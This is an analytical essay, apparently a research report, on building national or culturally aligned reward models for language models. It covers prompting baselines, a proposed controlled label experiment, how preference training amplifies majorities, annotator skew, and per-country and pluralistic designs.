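Predicting what Jordanians would say tests a model's knowledge, and a model can do it well without changing the advice it gives. The prompt closest to ordinary use, in which the user mentions a country, reduced the gap by at most 0.038. Asking in the local language made the fit slightly worse for three of the four models. This is a reason to doubt the AceGPT team's assumption that a question in Arabic brings out Arab norms, although the test did not include GPT-4.

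Prompting worked best on religion. The prediction prompt reduced GPT-5.4's gap by 0.187 on questions about religion and science, but only by 0.010 to 0.025 across all topics for Britain, Canada and the United States. Questions about trust in institutions and views on democracy remained difficult, and Qwen's predictions on both topics were slightly worse than its original answers. A national project that tests its model mainly on religious questions may therefore attribute to training a change that a prompt could have produced.

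The study also tested three local models: Jais 2 for Arabic, YandexGPT for Russian and Airavata for Hindi. Asking Jais 2 to predict Arab respondents' answers increased its average gap by 0.022, whereas GPT-5.4's fell by 0.114. These scores measure change from each model's own English answers, so they don't show that Jais 2 ended up further from Arab opinion than GPT-5.4. A local model that starts closer has less room to improve.

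Putting example answers in the prompt can improve a model's answers more than naming a country does. In *Self-Alignment*, Choenni and Shutova (2025) gave Llama 3 8B five survey questions with the majority's answers before each new question. For American values in English, this improved the model's answers on 73% of the items where it had not already matched the majority every time. American values in English are an easy test, but training a model on survey answers should at least work better than putting the same answers in the prompt.

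A tuned model should also beat the simple rule of always giving the most common answer to each question, whoever the respondent is. In Ziaei's experiments, SFT and DPO on WVS answers each raised a Qwen model's accuracy by more than 14 points, to about 53%, but the simple rule would have scored 52.6%.

### A test that would isolate the local judgments

To find out what a local reward model adds, the Jordanian team would use the same foreign base model and the same SFT for every version, and change only the preference labels. The questions and both answers in each pair would stay the same.

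The first reward model would learn from Jordanian annotators' choices between pairs of Arabic answers. For the second, the team would translate the same pairs into English, have Americans judge them, and attach the American labels to the Arabic originals. For the third, the team would pick the preferred answer at random. It should do this only for pairs that take opposite sides on a contested question, and keep the Jordanian labels on the rest. Otherwise the third model would also not learn to favor accurate, clear answers, and Jordanians might prefer the first model for reasons unrelated to values.

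Suppose the model gives answer B, the more traditional advice, 30% of the time after SFT. Among the annotators, 70% of the Jordanians and 40% of the Americans prefer B. With β at 0.5, the formula for preference training predicts the following shares.

| Version | Predicted share of B | What a comparison with the native version would show |
|---|---|---|
| Native labels | 70% | – |
| American labels on translated pairs | 16% | Whether it matters whose judgments the model learns from |
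| Random labels on contested pairs | 30% | Whether the labels matter, or further training alone changes the answers |
| SFT only | 30% | The total effect of preference training |
| SFT only, with Jordan named in the prompt | Unknown | Whether the local labels do more than an instruction |

Real training will not match these figures exactly. The team should train each version several times with different random seeds, because the results of a single run could differ by chance.

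The test should include new questions on topics in the training data and questions on topics that the training left out. Local people should help choose the questions. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* had more than 700 participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, who answered only questions they had rated highly for importance, realism and cultural distinctiveness. Choosing culturally distinctive questions makes differences easier to detect, but it would overstate how often they arise in ordinary use. The study also found that people's scores on general questionnaires only weakly predicted their priorities in specific situations, which is another reason to test the model on specific situations.

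Jordanian raters who had not labeled any training data would then compare the versions' answers without knowing which model wrote them. They should come from different regions, age groups and levels of religious observance. The team should ask them separately which answer is better written and which is closer to what they think is right, because a single overall preference mixes the two. The team could also show translations of the answers to a new group of Americans. If the Americans prefer the native version by as much as the Jordanians do, that version has probably learned to write better answers in general rather than more Jordanian ones.

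The team would need a fairly large panel, because an 80% chance of detecting a 55–45 preference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 780 independent judgments, not counting ties. Several judgments of the same answer are not independent, so a few dozen questions would not be enough.

### The closest published studies

No published study appears to combine these elements, though three come close in different ways. *Value Drifts* best isolates the effect of the labels because Bhatia and colleagues reversed them on the same pairs, but local people supplied neither the labels nor the verdicts. Sencar and colleagues used blind human judges but had no version with foreign or random labels.

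Guo and colleagues come closest to testing whether the source of the judgments matters, though their native and general data also differ in subject matter. The translated sets each had about 2,000 Arabic pairs, while CARE had 644 Arabic training questions. The researchers also compared the results with prompting.

CARE would still be a good starting point for the full test, partly because nine additional native speakers rated a sample of its answers to check agreement. A new team would have to add contested questions, have foreign raters score the same answers, and recruit a much larger panel to judge the trained models.

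## Whose values does a national reward model represent?

The Jordanian team's reward model gives each answer only one score, though its annotators will have disagreed with one another. Even if the model predicted their choices perfectly, whose values the score represents would depend on whom the team hired as annotators and how training combined their choices.

### How 60% becomes 98%

Suppose 60% of a country prefers answer A to answer B, and the annotators split the same way. The best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the language model starts by giving each answer half the time, training multiplies the odds of A by 1.5^(1/β). The table shows the predicted share of A for this majority and two others.

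| β | 51% prefer A | 60% prefer A | 70% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 69% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At β = 0.1, a common setting, the model gives the minority's answer in about 2% of replies, although 40% of people prefer it. At AceGPT's setting of 0.01, even a 51% majority's answer would appear in nearly all replies if training ran to completion. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse" and stress that it can happen even when the reward model is perfect.

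Their remedy replaces the penalty for leaving the reference model with a bonus for varied answers. The optimal model then gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r), which reproduces the 60–40 split exactly. This also removes the foreign model's initial probabilities from the formula, which might suit a national project. But the reference model helps keep the text fluent, and without it one of their Llama 2 models kept repeating the word "thank". They therefore limited the change to answers that resemble natural language. This version reduced a measure of mismatch with the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57.

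Reproducing the split isn't obviously what users want, either. A woman who asked twice whether to leave her husband could get opposite advice.

Many developers discard the minority's preferences even earlier, by taking a majority vote on each pair before they train the reward model. The 60–40 split then becomes 100–0, and no β can recover the minority's preferences. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined this practice in a hate-speech dataset with three annotators per post and found that the resulting models were overconfident on the posts where confidence was least justified. It is so far only a hypothesis that the same happens in reward models.

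### A hidden voting rule

With more than two answers, a reward model doesn't always give the majority's favorite the highest score. Suppose people compare three answers to the earlier question of whether a man must support the father who beat him: a firm yes, a balanced answer and a firm no. Fifty-five percent of the population rank them in that order. The other 45% like the balanced answer best and the firm yes least.

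| Answer | Preferred to the firm yes by | Preferred to the balanced answer by | Preferred to the firm no by | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm yes | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Balanced | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Firm no | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by this average, provided each answer can have its own score. Voting theorists call this the Borda rule. Here it favors the balanced answer, although 55% of people prefer the firm yes. If the developer takes majority votes first, the firm yes wins both of its comparisons and ranks first. Few projects report which method they use.

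The result also depends on which candidate answers people compare. If the foreign model had written nine near-copies of the firm yes, and people had no preference among them, each copy would average 51% and the balanced answer 50.5%, so the firm yes would win even though no one's preferences had changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to near-duplicates, but someone still has to decide which answers count as near-duplicates.

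The same 60–40 split can also arise in very different countries. Every community might divide 60–40, or three quarters of the population might prefer A by 80 to 20 while the remaining quarter, a religious minority, unanimously prefers B. The reward gap is the same in both cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't reveal such groups, and that rankings of three or more answers are needed. A project can at least look for them if it records which annotator made each choice and that person's background.

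### Who the judges are

Many of these projects relied on small or unusual groups. CARE had few raters, seven specialists judged answers for Sencar and colleagues, and the Polish project kept only annotators who agreed often enough with its experts. A small group can misrepresent a country even when its members are chosen at random. In the 60–40 country, a majority vote of five randomly chosen people would side with the minority 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for 101 people.

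Making a panel larger doesn't correct its skew, however. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the survey of 15,000 people described earlier, also built a preference dataset called Community Alignment, and 69% of its Indian annotators were men. Suppose 60% of men and 36% of women prefer answer A. In a population with equal numbers of each, 48% prefer A, but on a panel that is 69% male, 53% do. If a model starts out equally likely to give either answer and is trained at β = 0.1, it would give A 31% of the time with the balanced panel and 74% with the skewed one.

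Zhang and colleagues are unusually open about the other skews. About 74% of the Indian annotators were under 35 and 4% were 55 or older, partly because older people had trouble with the software and needed help by video call. Roughly four in five had completed post-secondary education. Everyone needed some English because the instructions were in English. The study also originally aimed to represent AI users rather than the whole country.

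The team recruited a second wave and selected subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but it couldn't balance education. For India, "ethnicity" meant Indo-Aryan, Dravidian or other, so the balanced subset could still contain too few Muslims or people from poor states. Indian participants worked in Hindi or English, which left out anyone who speaks only Tamil or Bengali. A project in an Arab country would face the same problem with dialects.

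In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of judges matters. Their 1,500 participants, all English-speaking crowdworkers, talked with 21 language models and rated the answers. Only the British and American samples, about 300 people each, were meant to match a census. The researchers repeatedly drew a group from each of these two samples, found the model that group rated highest on average, and measured how much everyone else liked that model.

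Smaller groups more often chose a model that the wider population liked less. In the American sample, the models chosen by groups of 100 men served the whole population worse than those chosen by mixed groups of the same size. The models chosen by groups of 100 white people seemed to serve the population slightly better on average, but left non-white people worse off. Even the most popular model was a participant's top choice only 45% of the time, out of the four or so shown.

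In *Whose Gold?* (2026), two groups of annotators disagreed substantially about individual answers but still produced the same ranking of six models. A team that compares only overall rankings could miss this disagreement and conclude that it doesn't matter which annotators it hires.

PRISM records both the country of birth and the country of residence of each participant, and its 75 countries are countries of birth. A national project that recruits native speakers online should record both too, since someone who left Amman for London at 18 may no longer judge a question about marriage the way their cousins in Jordan would.

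### Differences within and between countries

The 15,000-person survey suggests that people within a country differ more from one another than countries do. If so, a national reward model addresses the smaller difference. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries, matched to the population on age, gender, education and region. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday requests, such as a wedding toast or help talking to their mother. Zhang and colleagues found that people within each country varied widely on Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions, but that these dimensions explained little of the variation between countries.

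They suggest that this is because the requests were not political. Their analysis may also understate national differences, because it left out every case in which someone chose the foreign model's ordinary answer. Americans chose that answer 61% of the time and Indians 35%, and it usually leaned secular-rational or self-expressive.

Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so the data show how opinion divides on the same question. But the team told the model that drafted these shared prompts to avoid politics and human rights. PRISM invited people to discuss controversial subjects, but only one person rated each conversation. Neither dataset directly shows how people in a country divide over the same answers about abortion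 or blasphemy.

### A reward model for each country

Oh and colleagues used PRISM to train a separate reward model for each of seven countries: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They call these countries minorities because American and British participants dominate the data, so their "minority" results don't concern groups within a country.

The SCPO method compares local choices with those of a general reward model. It drops most of the pairs on which the two agree, because these add nothing specific to the country, and gives less weight to pairs on which they disagree strongly. For example, if the general model scores the locally rejected answer as four times as likely to be preferred as the locally chosen one, the pair gets a quarter of the normal weight. The table shows how often reward models built on a small OpenAssistant model predicted local choices.

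| Country | General model | Ordinary local training | SCPO, filtered and weighted | SCPO, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 51.64% | 60.93% | 67.65% | 63.39% |
| Canada | 60.40% | 63.58% | 64.45% | 66.09% |
| New Zealand | 56.55% | 62.58% | 61.93% | 62.30% |
| Average of seven | 58.55% | 62.12% | 62.72% | 63.42% |

Mexico had the largest gain, of up to 7 points, while the average gain over ordinary training was at most 1.3 points. Mexico's published scores are consistent with a test of 122 pairs and, if so, its gain represents about eight more correct predictions. With the larger Tülu 3 reward model, the best average was 63.01%, compared with 62.86% for ordinary training.

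On GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions, SCPO raised average similarity to national answers from 82.99 to 89.68. That average covers four countries where SCPO had already done well, and Australia's score fell slightly.

The weighting is harder to justify for cultural re-alignment. Oh and colleagues treat strong disagreement with the general model as a possible sign of error or extreme opinion, and some of the examples they print are garbled or abusive, but strong disagreement may also reflect different values. On pairs where local people's preferences differed from the general model's, the tuned SCPO models matched the local preference only 29% of the time. A country whose views on family differ sharply from the general model's could lose the judgments it most wanted to add.

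### One standard, many views or a personal model

The best argument for a shared national standard is that a public system needs some standard, and citizens can hold their own government accountable for it. *Living constitutions* (2026) argues that a publicly mandated model can claim a democratic legitimacy that commercial AI cannot, and that without such a standard a country is left with the foreign provider's norms. It proposes that people with diverse perspectives repeatedly draft, test and revise the model's written principles. Lu and colleagues add that a model that assumes another country's law can give unlawful advice. The case for a shared standard is strong in a benefits office or a court, where two citizens with the same question should get the same answer, but weaker when a grieving person asks for comfort.

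Public ownership alone doesn't make a national reward model legitimate, since nobody elected the annotators. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) is skeptical of the broader rhetoric about AI sovereignty. Its examples include the chipmaker Nvidia's pitch that countries should "codify" their culture, and it warns that such appeals can support extractive data work.

Critics of national averages say a country is the wrong unit. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a study of European opinion, warns that a majority profile disregards minority perspectives, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own country models. Kirk and colleagues' experiment shows that this harm may not appear in the average. A defender can reply that any single answer will disappoint someone, and that the Borda rule often favors answers few people strongly dislike. The rule protects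 minorities when an acceptable compromise exists, but some questions have none, and it can also make the model bland.

A project could instead preserve the disagreement. Halpern and colleagues survey methods that train several reward models, either one for each cluster of annotators or a set whose combined choices match the population's. The system can then present several views, write a consensus statement or follow the view the user selects. This suits contested questions well because the user learns that people around them disagree. But someone still has to decide which views to include, and whether to include one held by 2% of the country. Some users won't want a list of views at all. In the Arabic study by Altinisik and colleagues, native speakers marked answers down for being too neutral.

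The most fine-grained option is to adapt the model to each user, and the wide disagreement within countries is the best argument for it. Some methods estimate a person's preferences from a handful of choices by comparing that person with other users. Halpern and colleagues report the main objection, that such a model may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think. Kirk and colleagues add that a preference can go against a person's own interests or other people's, so developers should not satisfy every preference. A personal model also needs a default for users it knows nothing about, and choosing that default again raises the question of whose values should represent the country.

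These positions conflict less if they apply to different uses. A country could set one standard for legal and official information, show the range of local views on contested moral questions, and let users choose a tradition for religious guidance, as in the earlier schools of law example. The country would still have to decide which questions count as contested, and its government may prefer to treat only a few that way.

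### Public opinion or official positions

The mathematics of a reward model is the same whether its labels come from a population or a ministry. Suppose the 60–40 country's annotators receive a guideline that says answer B, the minority's choice, is correct, and 98% of their labels follow it. The developer can still truthfully say that native annotators supplied every label, but the reward gap is now ln 49, or about 3.9, in favor of B. Even at β = 1, a model that initially gave both answers equally often will give B 98% of the time after training.

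Some governments openly want models to follow official positions. According to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), China's government oversees language models strictly to keep them in line with socialist ideology. Required positions are found in more than one kind of state. The Polish annotators received guidance on non-discriminatory language, and the AceGPT team told GPT-4 to respect both Arab beliefs and Arab laws, although a citizen may disagree with the law. Such rules can be defensible, but a developer shouldn't present the result as public opinion.

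Outsiders can tell the two apart only if the project publishes enough about its annotators and their instructions.

| What the project publishes | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Full instructions and worked examples | Whether annotators gave their own opinions or applied a rule |
| Each person's labels, under a pseudonym | How far people disagreed before any majority vote |
| Region, education, sex, religion, dialect and country of residence | Whose judgments are missing |
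| Reasons for dismissing annotators and discarding questions | Whether the project removed dissent along with careless work |
| β and the model's answers before and after training | How much training enlarged the majority |

Zhang and colleagues published their instructions, which told annotators to rely "solely on your own opinion" and to ignore what the company might value. They also removed more than 350 people for poor work. One check mixed a single relevant answer with unrelated ones, such as a recipe in reply to a request for a school essay, so failing it shows inattention rather than an unpopular opinion. An annotator could fail the Polish test, which measured agreement with experts, by holding a different opinion.

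With individual labels, outsiders could also compare the annotators with a national survey. If a survey finds a 60–40 split and 98 of 100 annotators choose the same side of a closely matched pair, the instructions or the recruitment probably explain the difference. This check works less well where people are afraid to answer surveys honestly. Publishing an annotator's religion, region and opinions in such a country could also put that person at risk, even under a pseudonym. The project could instead release combined figures and let an independent body inspect the individual records.
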